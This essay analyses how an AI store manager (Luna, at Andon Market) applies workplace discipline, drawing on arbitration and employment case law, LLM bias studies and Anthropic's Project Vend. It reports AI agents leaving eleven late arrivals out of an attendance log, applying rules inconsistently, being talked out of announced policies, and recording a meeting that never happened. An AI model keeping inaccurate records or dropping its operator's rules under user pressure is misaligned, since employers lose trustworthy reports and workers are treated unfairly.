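Aaron's *The Uses of the Past in Arbitration* (1955) contains a deliberately awkward example. A company dismisses a worker named Wallen for repeated, unexcused absence. In the past year it has dismissed three other employees under the same rule, but has disciplined five others mildly or not at all. Two of the three it dismissed had less serious absences than three of the five it kept. Wallen's record falls in the middle, and nobody seems to have acted in bad faith.

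The union would call this arbitrary. The company would reply that it had judged each person individually, and that past leniency shouldn't stop it from dismissing someone who deserves it. Aaron thought there was no single correct answer and suspected that many arbitrators had decided such cases both ways.

Aaron was more certain about two cases he remembered. In one, a worker got a two-day suspension for running in the aisles, which the plant's rules prohibited but its supervisors often ignored. On the same day, a supervisor from another department caught someone else running in the same aisle and gave him only a verbal reprimand. Aaron thought it would be wrong in principle to uphold a suspension like that. In the other case, a company had dismissed a worker for stealing scrap material, although it had only suspended three or four people who stole more valuable property. They were long-serving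 workers close to retirement, and dismissal could have cost them a pension. The company had also dismissed other thieves. Aaron thought this was a sound policy, applied with some mercy.

He concluded that arbitrators shouldn't confuse uniformity with consistency. An employer that keeps the same purpose and method may still reach different results, because people and situations differ. The reason for the difference is what matters. Mittenthal relied on this point when he defended dismissing a new recruit for fighting, after long-serving workers had only been suspended. He added that dismissal is not the same penalty for someone with one year's service as for someone with twenty.

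An inconsistency can have a cause and still be unfair. The two runners were treated differently because they met different supervisors, which had nothing to do with what either of them did. Many inconsistencies in an AI agent's decisions would be of this kind. Suppose Luna warns one late worker when the handbook happens to be in its context window, then lets another off the following week when it isn't. An engineer with access to the logs could explain the difference exactly, but that would give the first worker no reason to accept the warning.

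### The British approach

British tribunals are wary of arguments from comparison. An employee there can challenge a dismissal as unfair by statute, without a union contract, and the tribunal asks whether dismissal was within the range of reasonable responses. In *Hadjioannou v Coral Casinos Ltd* (1981), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that an employer's treatment of other people can be relevant in three situations:

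1. The employer has led employees to believe that it will overlook certain conduct, or at least won't dismiss anyone for it.
2. Its decisions in other cases suggest that the reason it gave for the dismissal isn't the real one.
3. It was more lenient in truly parallel circumstances, which suggests that dismissal was unreasonable and a lesser penalty would have been appropriate.

The worker in San Francisco could have argued that Luna's replies had led them to believe it would tolerate lateness. To argue from parallel circumstances, the worker would have had to point to a colleague who was late about as often and kept the job. The judge, Waterhouse, expected few cases to be similar enough for that argument. He also thought it would be "most regrettable" if tribunals pushed employers towards rules of thumb or codes, because the law required them to consider the individual employee's case.

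The Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *MBNA Ltd v Mr M Jones* (2015) shows how strictly tribunals read "truly parallel". At a bank's anniversary party at Chester Racecourse, an employee, Jones, punched a colleague, Battersby, in the face. Later that night, Battersby sent him seven texts threatening violence. The same manager handled both disciplinary cases. He dismissed Jones but gave Battersby a final written warning, because he thought that the punch had provoked the texts and that Battersby didn't mean to carry out the threats.

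An employment judge ruled that Jones's dismissal was unfair because the manager had applied different standards of provocation to Jones and Battersby on the same day. The Appeal Tribunal overturned the ruling because the cases weren't similar enough. Jones had hit someone at a work event, while Battersby had made threats that he never carried out. The tribunal said that if it was reasonable to dismiss Jones, any undue leniency to Battersby was "neither here nor there".

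This is a sensible limit on how far a tribunal should second-guess an employer, but it doesn't show that the manager was even-handed. He may well have been too generous to Battersby, and the manager who heard Jones's appeal thought the bank should have dismissed both men. An AI manager could hold two workers to different standards and still recommend a lawful dismissal, so an operator that wants to treat its staff fairly has to compare decisions with each other as well as check that each is reasonable by itself.

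### The standard for US federal employees

The US Merit Systems Protection Board has changed how it compares employees' penalties more than once. In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), it listed 12 factors for judging a penalty, including consistency with the penalties other employees had received for the same or similar offences. For decades afterwards, the Board compared employees only if their offences were closely similar and they worked in the same unit under the same supervisors.

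From 2010 the Board was much more flexible, and broad similarity between cases was enough to make the employer explain why the penalties differed. In one case, the Postal Service fired a mail handler after an arrest for possessing cocaine and marijuana. The Board upheld a decision to reduce the penalty to a 90-day suspension because another employee at the same facility had kept their job after trying to smuggle marijuana into a prison. The offences differed, but the Board considered the smuggling more serious.

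The Board returned to a stricter approach in *Singh v. U.S. Postal Service* (2022). The Postal Service had demoted Singh, a transport manager in Los Angeles, for misusing his position and for improper conduct. He wanted nationwide records of how it had treated similar misconduct, but received only two years of records from California and Hawaii. The Board found these records sufficient. It held that a comparator's misconduct or circumstances must closely resemble the employee's own, and that people from other units or supervisory chains usually won't qualify. The employee must show that the employer "knowingly and unjustifiably treated employees differently". Even then, the inconsistency is only one factor in judging the penalty.

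As an exception, employees with different managers can be compared when their cases are unusually closely connected. In *Williams v. Social Security Administration*, a federal appeals court let an employee who had taken part in a tax-fraud scheme compare his treatment with that of its organiser, who had a different manager.

In a footnote to *Singh*, the Board worried that if comparisons were too loose, one manager's unwise leniency could force another to go easy on serious misconduct years later. The concern is reasonable, but it could also excuse an employer that never checks whether its managers apply the same rule.

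The Board changed the wider framework again in September 2026 with *Determining the Appropriate Penalty for Federal Employees Charged With Misconduct*. The Board now asks whether the penalty was within tolerable limits of reasonableness in all the circumstances, and no longer requires all 12 factors in every case. One commenter on the proposal objected that comparisons are the most concrete way for an employee to show that a penalty was arbitrary. The Board answered that comparator evidence remains relevant and that *Singh* still applies. The rule took effect on 5 October, according to the law firm Tully Legal.

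Comparisons may still become harder to make. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office has separately proposed narrowing the choice of comparators and reopened that rulemaking in September. None of this binds a private company such as Andon Labs.

### When unequal treatment suggests a hidden motive

A worker can also use a comparison to show why the employer acted. The National Labor Relations Board relied on one in *Genpak* (2023), a case about a factory in Alabama. According to SHRM, a US association of human-resources professionals, a supervisor was looking through camera footage for someone else when he noticed an employee standing by the time clock for about ten minutes before clocking out. The employee had been one of the main organisers of a union campaign. The company gave him a final written warning for "stealing time".

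Other workers had received lighter penalties for similar or worse conduct. One took 34 minutes and got a verbal warning. Another slept in a maintenance shed while on the clock, missed compulsory safety meetings, and got a non-final written warning. The company had also suspended the organiser a few days before the union election, though it later recalled him and paid him for the time.

In such cases, the employer must show that it would have imposed the same discipline without the union activity. The company couldn't show this for the final warning, so the warning was unlawful. But it later dismissed him for leaning his whole upper body past the guards of a running machine, and the Board upheld the dismissal. According to the NLRB's (2023) summary, the company had shown that he broke its zero-tolerance safety policy.

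The comparisons in *Genpak* were much rougher than British tribunals require, since sleeping in a shed isn't very similar to loitering by a clock. That was acceptable because the organiser wasn't claiming a right to the same penalty as the sleeper. The lighter penalties only had to make the company's explanation hard to believe, which they did together with the timing of the suspension.

An employer with a hidden motive could bias an AI manager's decisions without giving it a biased instruction, by choosing whose records it reviews. At Andon Market, human staff chose whose record Luna would review, though there is no sign of an improper motive. A different employer could ask its agent to review only union supporters. The agent might judge every file by the same standard and still discipline only that group. Detecting this would require comparing the reviewed workers with others who had similar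 records but whose files nobody asked the agent to open.

### Is an upgraded agent the same decision-maker?

The *Singh* Board gives weight to whether two employees had the same supervisor because human managers can reasonably differ in their judgement. This test is hard to apply to Luna, whose underlying model has probably changed at least twice. If Luna excused one worker's lateness under the old model and warned a colleague for the same lateness under the new one, Andon Labs could say that the two workers had different managers.

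A change of model would be a poor excuse for treating the two workers differently. Staff still deal with a manager called Luna, which has the same job, handbook and files. Andon Labs also chose both models and the date of the switch, while an employer has much less control over how two human supervisors differ. It would be better to treat Luna as one decision-maker for as long as its role and authority stay the same, and to require the operator to prove that a change of model explains an inconsistency. The operator could test this by giving the old case to the new model. If the new model would have warned the first worker too, the upgrade probably caused the inconsistency, but it still wouldn't be a difference between the workers.

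A larger employer might run many copies of the same agent, each managing a few people. This resembles the case of the two runners and their supervisors, except that the copies have the same model and rules, so differences between their decisions are harder to justify. Their decisions may still differ because each copy has a different history in its context window, and because models usually generate text with some randomness.

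Chance alone can have a large effect on how an agent treats identical cases. When Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with GPT-4o, the model recommended it in 20 per cent of runs. If GPT-4o judged two workers with identical records once each, independently and at that rate, there would be a 32 per cent chance that it would recommend dismissing only one of them. There would be no reason for the difference. An operator could avoid much of this inconsistency by running each serious case several times and sending it to a human whenever the answers conflict.

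An agent that has lost all trace of an earlier case can't knowingly treat the next one differently. If a tribunal applied the knowledge requirement in the *Singh* standard to the agent alone, an operator would have a stronger defence if its agent had a worse memory system. It would make more sense to ask what the operator knew or could have found in its logs. No known tribunal has ruled on this.

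The employer also has to compare decisions made at the same stage. In a case the Federal Circuit (2021) decided, the Postal Service had removed a Chicago mail carrier named Holmes for buying marijuana from a colleague while on duty and in uniform. It had initially removed all seven others charged with buying from that colleague. Arbitrators later reduced some of those penalties, but Sgarlat explains in *Penalties Mitigated in Arbitration, after an Agency Decision* that this didn't mean the Postal Service had treated Holmes unequally. Andon Labs couldn't rely on the same reasoning if Luna recommended dismissing two workers and a human at the company spared one of them, because the employer itself would have made the differing decision, even though Luna had been consistent.

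### What experiments have found

Most research on unequal treatment by language models concerns hiring. Researchers typically give a model two applications that are identical except for the applicant's name or another sign of their group, then compare its answers. No known experiment does this for discipline, for example by giving a model the same lateness record under two names.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) is fairly close to this subject. It includes a case about whether to dismiss a remorseful employee with difficult personal circumstances or use progressive discipline. But it examines whether models' moral reasoning is internally consistent, not whether they would treat another employee the same way.

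In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five models set out how a human-resources robot should handle an unsupported anonymous accusation against a manager. All of them sent the complaint to an inquiry, and none used a stereotype. But when the researchers added a cultural label to the scene, every model changed the procedure, though the structural changes were concentrated in one model, Qwen. Under the label "USA (Native American)", the same complaint went through a procedure with a chain of 16 states. It isn't clear who gains, because a longer procedure might protect the accused manager or just delay the outcome. Still, checking the models' output only for offensive language would have missed the difference.

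The clearest effect sizes come from hiring. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested how the wording of job adverts affected six models that anyone can download. When an advert used agentic language, which stresses traits such as ambition and independence, the models gave female candidates lower scores. The rank-biserial correlation was 0.309, which means that a random score from the higher set would beat one from the lower set about 65 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. If neither set tended to be higher, the figure would be 50 per cent. Communal language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed the penalty.

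Adverts with coded hints about who was unwelcome had a much larger effect on non-White candidates, with correlations between 0.646 and 0.758, or about 82 to 88 per cent on the same scale. The main cause was the label stating the candidate's group. An employer can remove that label from an application, but it would be much harder to hide a person's group from a manager like Luna, which has its employees' names and sees them on camera.

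By contrast, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. Alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, strengthened these tendencies. Both studies may be right, because they used different tests and only one varied the wording of adverts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the choice of test can affect a model's decisions about as much as the person's group does. An operator therefore can't predict from general findings about language models whom its own agent will favour. It has to test that agent with its own handbook and the kind of messages its staff send.

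A small shop has too few real cases to test for bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 48,048 pairs of résumés to test each model for gender bias, measuring the gap between the percentages of men and women the model would call back. Andon Market has had only a handful of employees. Instead of waiting for more cases, Andon Labs could replay the July review many times, changing only the worker's name, and see whether the recommendation changes.

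Even that replay would miss bias in the records. Suppose two workers are each late 12 times, but the agent logs eight of the first worker's late arrivals and only four of the second's because the second is friendlier in messages. A later review could treat every logged event identically and still recommend a harsher penalty for the first worker. Luna's log was incomplete, so this kind of error could easily have occurred. To detect it, a tester would have to start the replay before the first late arrival and let the agent build the record itself. Hiring experiments don't need to do this because a résumé is already complete when the agent receives it.

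### Exceptions and lapses

Some people would object that perfect consistency is the wrong goal. A good manager doesn't punish someone for being late on the morning their child went to hospital. Sahota (2026), in *AI Is a Stickler for the Rules, but Rules Don't See Everything*, argues that "AI's greatest governance risk is consistency at scale". He imagines fraud investigators who keep overriding the same kind of alert. Their managers think they are ignoring the system, but the investigators may have learned from thousands of cases that the behaviour that triggers it is usually innocent. A company that automates the written rule would lose that knowledge.

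The law sometimes requires different treatment. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) gives the example of the US Civil Rights Act, under which employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. A manager that gave everyone who missed a shift the same warning could break the law if one of them had missed it to worship.

This is a good argument against applying rules mechanically, but it doesn't excuse what happened at Andon Market. Sahota expects a machine to apply a rule the same way to its first case and its millionth, which fairly describes conventional software but not Luna. His investigators also had a reason for each override, even if nobody had written it down. Luna isn't known to have had a reason for leaving eleven late arrivals out of its log.

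When a manager makes an exception, they see that the rule applies, decide not to enforce it this time, and can say why. In a lapse, the manager makes no such decision. The worker goes unpunished either way and may not notice the difference, but the two affect everyone else differently. Suppose Luna had written "12 minutes late, train cancelled, told me before the shift". A colleague whose train was cancelled the next week could ask for the same treatment, and one who overslept would know that the note didn't help their case. Telling the worker that reason would also have made clear that the attendance rule was still in force, which "no worries" does not.

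Human managers often skip such notes because writing them takes time and feels petty. An AI agent can write one in seconds, so it has less excuse. The note should be brief, though, since people can be late because of illness, pregnancy or family trouble, and other staff don't need the details.

A written reason is only weak evidence that the agent had a good reason, because the agent may have decided just to please whoever was writing to it. The agent should therefore give its reason before or with the decision, and someone should check whether it accepts the same reason from the next person who offers it. If Luna excused a cancelled train for a worker who apologised charmingly but not for one who sent a curt message, the train wasn't Luna's real reason for excusing the first worker.

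Recorded exceptions could also be unfair. Workers who explain themselves fluently, or who know they can ask, will probably get more exceptions than workers who keep quiet. But an employer can spot that pattern in a list of exceptions and correct it. Some of the eleven late arrivals missing from Luna's log may have deserved leniency, but nobody can now tell which, so a colleague who was late for the same reason would have had no precedent to cite.

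## What does a lapse cost, and who pays?

Luna's lapses slightly harm a colleague who has no precedent to cite. They also harmed the shop, the dismissed worker and Andon Labs, or would have if the facts had been slightly different. The shop's missing money attracted the most attention, but it had little to do with lateness.

### The shop's lost trade

Some of the leave Luna approved closed the shop, and the late worker once opened it 68 minutes behind schedule. Andon Labs owed about $7,500 a month in rent whether or not the shop was open, so the lost hours cost it the profit on the sales it missed.

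The lapses probably cost the shop very little. Good Morning America reported in April that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. If those sales took between ten and thirty days, the shop was selling $67 to $200 worth of goods a day. If each of the seven leave approvals that reportedly closed the store did so for one day, they would have cost roughly $470 to $1,400 in sales. The lost profit would have been smaller, because the shop still had the unsold candles. If the shop was open eight hours a day, a 68-minute delay would have cost $9 to $28 in sales.

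The shop's total losses were much larger. Its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews, and Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management and poor business sense. (The Hustle has the shop "down $62k", probably because it mistook the remaining balance for the loss.) But four months' rent and the stock Luna had bought by April add up to $45,000, more than the $38,800 the shop lost. Poor business sense is a more plausible cause than leniency, since Luna spent $700 on prints of its own art and often reordered products that didn't sell.

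The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, oversimplifies by attributing the financial harm directly to the agent's decisions. Andon Labs signed the lease, and a stricter manager would have owed the same rent. The losses also seem to have continued without the tardy worker. The screen that KQED photographed in the shop shows $26,247.21. If that is the current balance, the shop has lost about another $35,000 since August.

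Having staff arrive on time wouldn't have guaranteed sales either. The Next Web describes two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division who tried to buy mugs in June. The employee was there, but Luna was offline and nobody had authorised the employee to take payment. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) gives a price of $28 a mug, so the delayed sale was worth about $56, at least twice as much as the late opening.

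Lateness would cost a busier business far more. A bakery that took $4,000 a day, a quarter of it in the first hour, would lose up to $1,000 in sales by opening an hour late, and it couldn't sell much of the leftover bread the next day.

### The worker and the colleagues

The dismissed worker lost a job and, if nobody gave a clear warning, the best chance of keeping it. Leniency mostly postponed the loss, though it brought extra weeks of wages. A worker dismissed by a stricter manager in May would have started looking for another job then. If the search takes eight weeks whenever it begins, the worker goes without eight weeks' pay either way.

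An early warning could have prevented that loss, but only if the worker had responded to it, and someone who was late for 17 of 23 shifts might not have. But on those assumptions, even a one-in-four chance of saving the job would have been worth two weeks' pay to the worker, and Luna would have needed to send only one email.

Colleagues have to do extra work. When two people share a shift and one is late, the other has to open the shop and serve everyone alone. Punctual workers may also wonder why they bother. The Journal of Accountancy warns managers that staff who are rarely absent are watching, and may start to miss more work themselves if they see absences go unaddressed.

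This is management advice rather than a measured effect, and Andon Labs' figures don't clearly show lateness spreading to other staff. The colleagues may have kept their own standards, or four months may have been too short for the habit to spread.

### How often do arbitrators reverse a dismissal?

A unionised employer's largest cost may come after it finally enforces the rule and dismisses a worker. An arbitrator who reinstates the worker can also order the employer to pay all or part of the wages lost since the dismissal.

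Employers lose such cases fairly often, at least in part. In a 1995 study of 994 public-sector disciplinary cases, summarised by the US consultancy Dolan Consulting Group, arbitrators fully upheld the employer's decision in about half and reduced or overturned it in the rest. That proportion can't be applied to all dismissals, because the study included lesser penalties and because arbitrators mostly see the closer cases. Unions drop many hopeless grievances, and employers settle many when their own position is weak.

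Cooper, Bognanno and Befort (2018) used 2,055 disciplinary awards to test common claims about arbitrators, such as the claim that most of them require progressive discipline even when the contract doesn't mention it. Arbitrators cited mitigating factors in 454 of the decisions. They cited a penalty that was too severe in 154 of those (about 34 per cent) and a lack of progressive discipline in 123 (about 27 per cent). The decisions citing a lack of progressive discipline are only 6 per cent of the whole sample, but they are the ones Andon Labs would have had to worry about if Luna's written warning never reached the worker.

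The evidence supports calling inconsistent enforcement a common reason for reversal in arbitration, but it doesn't establish a precise rate. *A study of reversal determinants in discipline and discharge arbitration awards* examined 269 private-sector cases and identified five primary causes of reversal. One was arbitrary, capricious or disparate treatment of employees, and another was inappropriate administration of rules and job requirements. Inconsistent enforcement could fall under either. An arbitrator might also describe the same failure as a missing warning or an excessive penalty, so any single percentage would depend heavily on how the researchers sorted the awards.

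### What would back pay cost?

In an invented example, a shop with a union contract dismisses a worker who earned $24 an hour for 30 hours a week. An arbitrator reinstates the worker with back pay 26 weeks later.

- Lost wages: 30 × $24 × 26 = $18,720
- Earnings from another job in the meantime: $9,000
- Back pay owed: $18,720 − $9,000 = $9,720

The shop gets no work for the $9,720, and it has probably been paying a replacement as well. It may also owe legal fees and a share of the arbitrator's fee. The parties can disagree about how to calculate the back pay, for example over whether the worker looked hard enough for another job. Bognanno, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *The Conventional Wisdom of Discharge Arbitration Outcomes and Remedies*, examined how often arbitrators specify the method of calculation and how often they retain jurisdiction over back pay to settle later disputes.

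Suppose a person at the shop spends 15 minutes a week comparing the attendance log with the handbook, at a cost of $50 an hour. The check costs $12.50 a week, or $650 a year, so one back-pay award would cost as much as almost 15 years of checks.

That comparison overstates the check's value, because in most years a small shop would face no such award anyway. The check pays for itself through back pay alone only if it lowers the annual chance of a $9,720 award by about 6.7 percentage points. A reduction that large is unlikely at a shop with three employees. If the agent can do a reliable check itself for $1 a week, the required reduction falls to about half a percentage point, which is much more plausible. The check might also bring in some money by helping the shop open on time, though very little at Andon Market's level of sales.

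### Discrimination claims at a shop without a union

Andon Labs did not have to answer to an arbitrator, but discrimination law covers at-will workers too. If a worker cites unequal enforcement as evidence of bias, the employer has to explain why it punished one person and not another, which would be difficult when eleven late arrivals have no note beside them.

Andon Labs already has one such decision by Luna to explain. According to the magazine Success, Luna set pay for female employees $2 an hour below that of a man it hired. Over a year of full-time work, the gap comes to $4,160 for each woman. An employer that breaches California's equal-pay law can owe the shortfall, the same amount again as damages, and interest, so the bill for one worker could exceed $8,320. The employer has a defence if experience or another legitimate factor explains the whole difference. Luna's pay decisions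 weren't lapses in applying a rule, but a lawyer challenging one of its disciplinary decisions would bring them up.

Software can also repeat a mistake across many people. *From Hire to Fire* discusses two US hiring cases. In the first, the tutoring company iTutorGroup settled with a federal agency for $365,000 in 2023 after its software had automatically rejected older applicants. In the second, *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over forty applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's systems and got none. The court has let his age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action but has not yet decided whether the software discriminated. It also let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, so a company that supplies an AI manager might share liability with the firm that uses it.

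### Why the employer answers for its agent

An AI agent has no money and no legal personality, so a worker can't sue it. If employers weren't responsible for what their agents do, a company could escape its duties to staff by handing those duties to software.

Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page with the actual policy, which did not allow reductions after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied, but the airline refused.

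Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. He won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

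The decision doesn't bind a Californian court, or even other Canadian ones, and it concerned a customer rather than an employee. But its reasoning about responsibility easily extends to Luna's case. An employer is already responsible for what its human supervisors do in the course of their work, and Andon Labs gave Luna a supervisor's job.

The reasoning about the policy itself applies less well to Luna, because the chatbot misstated a rule while Luna failed to apply one. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's false statement and paid too much for his flights, so the tribunal could calculate his loss. The late worker could have read an accurate handbook and still have concluded from Luna's behaviour that lateness didn't matter. No single false statement misled the worker, and it's hard to calculate what they would have earned if they had been warned promptly. That is partly why disputes over unapplied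 rules tend to be about whether the employer may still punish someone, rather than about damages for a wrong answer.

Luna's message telling the worker not to worry too much about being late is closer to *Moffatt*. If Luna had written that three late arrivals carried no consequences, it would have misstated its own handbook. "No worries" is vaguer, and a court might read it as politeness.

Some of the employer's costs don't depend on what anyone believed. California generally requires time-and-a-half for the first eight hours on the seventh consecutive day of a workweek, as TechFeed notes in connection with the seven-day schedule Luna approved. At a hypothetical wage of $24 an hour, the extra pay would be $96. The employer owes it even if the worker asked for the shift and the agent had no information about the law.

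### Duties in California, Colorado and the EU

Since October 2025, California's employment-discrimination regulations have explicitly covered automated systems that make or assist decisions about staff. Luna's recommendation would be covered even though humans made the final decision. Employers with at least five employees must keep the data from such systems for four years. That would preserve Luna's messages, but it wouldn't fill in the eleven late arrivals missing from its log. Evidence that an employer tested its system for bias, or didn't, can also matter in a discrimination case.

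From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations add duties for larger and data-heavy businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in decisions such as dismissal. To avoid these duties, such a business needs a reviewer who understands the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Approving every recommendation without reading the file wouldn't be enough. Andon Labs' staff probably did enough in July, since they challenged Luna's first proposal, but the company may be too small to be covered.

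Colorado's law is less settled. Its 2024 AI act gave people the right to appeal an adverse automated decision, with human review where technically feasible, and required many employers to assess their systems and keep the records. In 2025 legislators postponed the start date to 30 June 2026, and proposals to rewrite the act continued, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to an employer's current duties.

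Mona's café is in Stockholm, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Having a human sign a dismissal letter may not avoid the restriction. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score was itself such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. An employee could make a similar argument about a dismissal that followed an agent's recommendation without any real review.

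The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used to decide promotions or dismissals or to monitor workers. Employers that use them will have to assign competent people to oversee them and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year EU legislators moved to postpone them to December 2027. A separate directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to terminate a platform worker's contract or account, which protects delivery riders, for example, but not a café's baristas. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

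These laws focus on record-keeping, human review and discrimination. An employer could comply with all of them while its agent ignored the attendance rule, as long as the agent ignored it for everyone and the employer kept the records.

### Strictness has costs too

A manager that strictly enforced every rule would save Andon Market very little in sales and might lose it more than it saved. When a worker opens 68 minutes late, the shop loses about a seventh of an eight-hour day. If the manager has dismissed that worker and nobody can cover the shift, the shop loses the whole day, as much time as about seven late openings. A shop with two or three employees may have many uncovered shifts while it looks for a replacement.

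The difference is even larger if the dismissal turns out to be wrongful. At the shop's early level of sales, the $9,720 in the invented back-pay example equals the trade lost in at least 340 late openings. An employer in that position has good reason to tolerate some lateness before dismissing anyone, but much less reason to delay a warning, which leaves the rota intact and makes any later dismissal easier to defend.

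Warnings can also go wrong, particularly if each one moves the worker closer to dismissal. California employers may not count protected sick leave as an absence that can lead to discipline. An agent that counted every missed shift would apply its rule consistently but break the law whenever someone took protected sick leave. Success raises a related worry about software that proposes discipline without knowing the context, such as a bereavement. The worker then has to explain a family death to get the warning removed, and some will accept the warning instead.

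Petersson's own agent was too soft, but in the long run he worries more about harshness. He told Inc., which The Star cites, that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals". If he is right, operators who write very strict instructions to correct for today's lenient agents may find that later models follow them more literally than intended.

Careful counting doesn't have to mean harsh penalties, however. Fortune (2026) reports that the retailer Target planned to introduce a points system in September 2026. Workers get a quarter of a point for arriving more than eight minutes late, one point for missing a shift without a manager's approval and three for missing one without telling anyone. Dismissal apparently comes at 12 points. Even if all 17 of the Andon Market worker's late arrivals had exceeded eight minutes and been recorded, they would have added up to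 only 4.25 points, not enough for dismissal.

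## How can an agent be made to keep its rules, or change them openly?

A points system like Target's needs a reliable count of late arrivals, which Luna didn't have. Software can easily supply the count, but the agent still has to act on it. Before Luna's shop opened, Anthropic and Andon Labs had tried several ways to make Claudius, the agent in Anthropic's lunchroom, more disciplined. Claudius had also abandoned a policy it had announced.

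### How Claudius went back to discounts

Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend* covers the first phase, in which the agent Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. Claudius had instructions to make a profit. Nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic, and they talked it into handing out discount codes over Slack. It also let people reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave away a tungsten cube.

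One employee questioned the point of a 25 per cent staff discount when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius called this an excellent point. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

This case is simpler than Luna's because nobody had to count anything or judge an excuse to see that Claudius was breaking its policy. The cause is uncertain. Claudius had a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, but Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius wrote this decision down. The policy may no longer have been in its context, or it may have been there and Claudius gave in to the next person who asked. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. It also called learning and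 memory substantial challenges in this phase.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's December follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes many changes to Claudius. Anthropic moved it to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and updated its instructions. Anthropic also gave it a system for tracking customers and orders, a tool for setting itself reminders, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its manager, set sales targets, and announced that all financial decisions needed the manager's approval.

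Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. After Seymour Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more per sale than a discount. It refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

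The approval rule therefore produced many requests but stopped few. Anthropic pointed out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Anthropic also thought the business might have started making money in spite of its manager. The move from discounts to refunds also suggests that tightening one rule in isolation may shift the leniency elsewhere. If Andon Labs had ordered Luna to issue a warning after three unexcused late arrivals, Luna might have excused more late arrivals.

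Anthropic gave more credit to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices and delivery times tended to increase, but they were more realistic. Anthropic wrote that it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists give a business a kind of institutional memory.

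This is plausible, but Project Vend can't establish it. Anthropic kept changing the models, tools and prompts, with no clear boundary between the phases. The customers, who were Anthropic staff, also grew tired of pressing for deals. A better model with the old procedures might have made some of the same gains.

### Tests of single remedies

Anthropic had run a more controlled test earlier in 2025, on the same model that powered the first Claudius. *The "think" tool* used τ-bench, which simulates customer-service tasks where an agent must follow a written company policy. On the airline tasks, the model succeeded 37 per cent of the time. This rose to 40 per cent when it had a tool for writing down its thoughts between steps, and to 57 per cent when the prompt also showed it how to list the rules that applied and check its planned action against them. The model had the policy in its context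 window in every version, so the improvement came from making it consult the rules at the right moment.

Reminders also help, but only partly. When Laban and colleagues revealed instructions piece by piece, repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised GPT-4o's average score from 59 to 65 per cent, compared with 93 per cent when it got the whole instruction at once. A single recap just before the final answer raised the score to 77 per cent, but a developer can use that method only if the software can identify the final answer in advance. *Drift No More?* (Dongre and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple reminders reduced drift in simulated conversations between users and agents.

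A stricter approach is to use software to check each planned action against the rules before it runs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) did this with *AgentSpec*, a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by coding agents and every hazardous action in a set of household-robot tasks. When a language model wrote the robot rules, about 96 per cent of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29 per cent of the hazards. People should therefore check the rules an agent writes before turning them into code.

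Andon Labs' hiring replays suggest a similar difference between a reminder and a fixed requirement, though they involved only one applicant. TechFeed reports that with the reminder, the agent called for a reference check in most replays, but in most it still recommended hiring the applicant without one. Only a fixed condition kept the applicant out of the real shop.

These results favour showing the agent its rule when a decision is due, and leaving the most important conditions outside its control. They are weaker evidence about a shop like Andon Market, because the experiments covered short tasks rather than months of work. *AgentSpec* also worked by blocking planned actions that agents shouldn't take. That kind of filter can't catch a failure like Luna's, which was to leave out an action it should have taken, because there is no plan to check.

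### The rule register

A workable system for Luna would start with a register, a single file of every rule in force. Each entry would state what triggers the rule, what evidence counts, what the agent must do, which exceptions it may make, and when someone will review the rule. Writing an entry exposes vague wording before it leads to a dispute. For example, a rule about "unexcused" late arrivals isn't ready to use if Luna can't say what evidence would show that an arrival was unexcused.

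Where possible, the evidence should come from outside the agent's own notes. While Claudius was confused and claimed to be human, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. A tablet by the shop door that records when staff clock in would be more reliable than Luna's memory of who was late.

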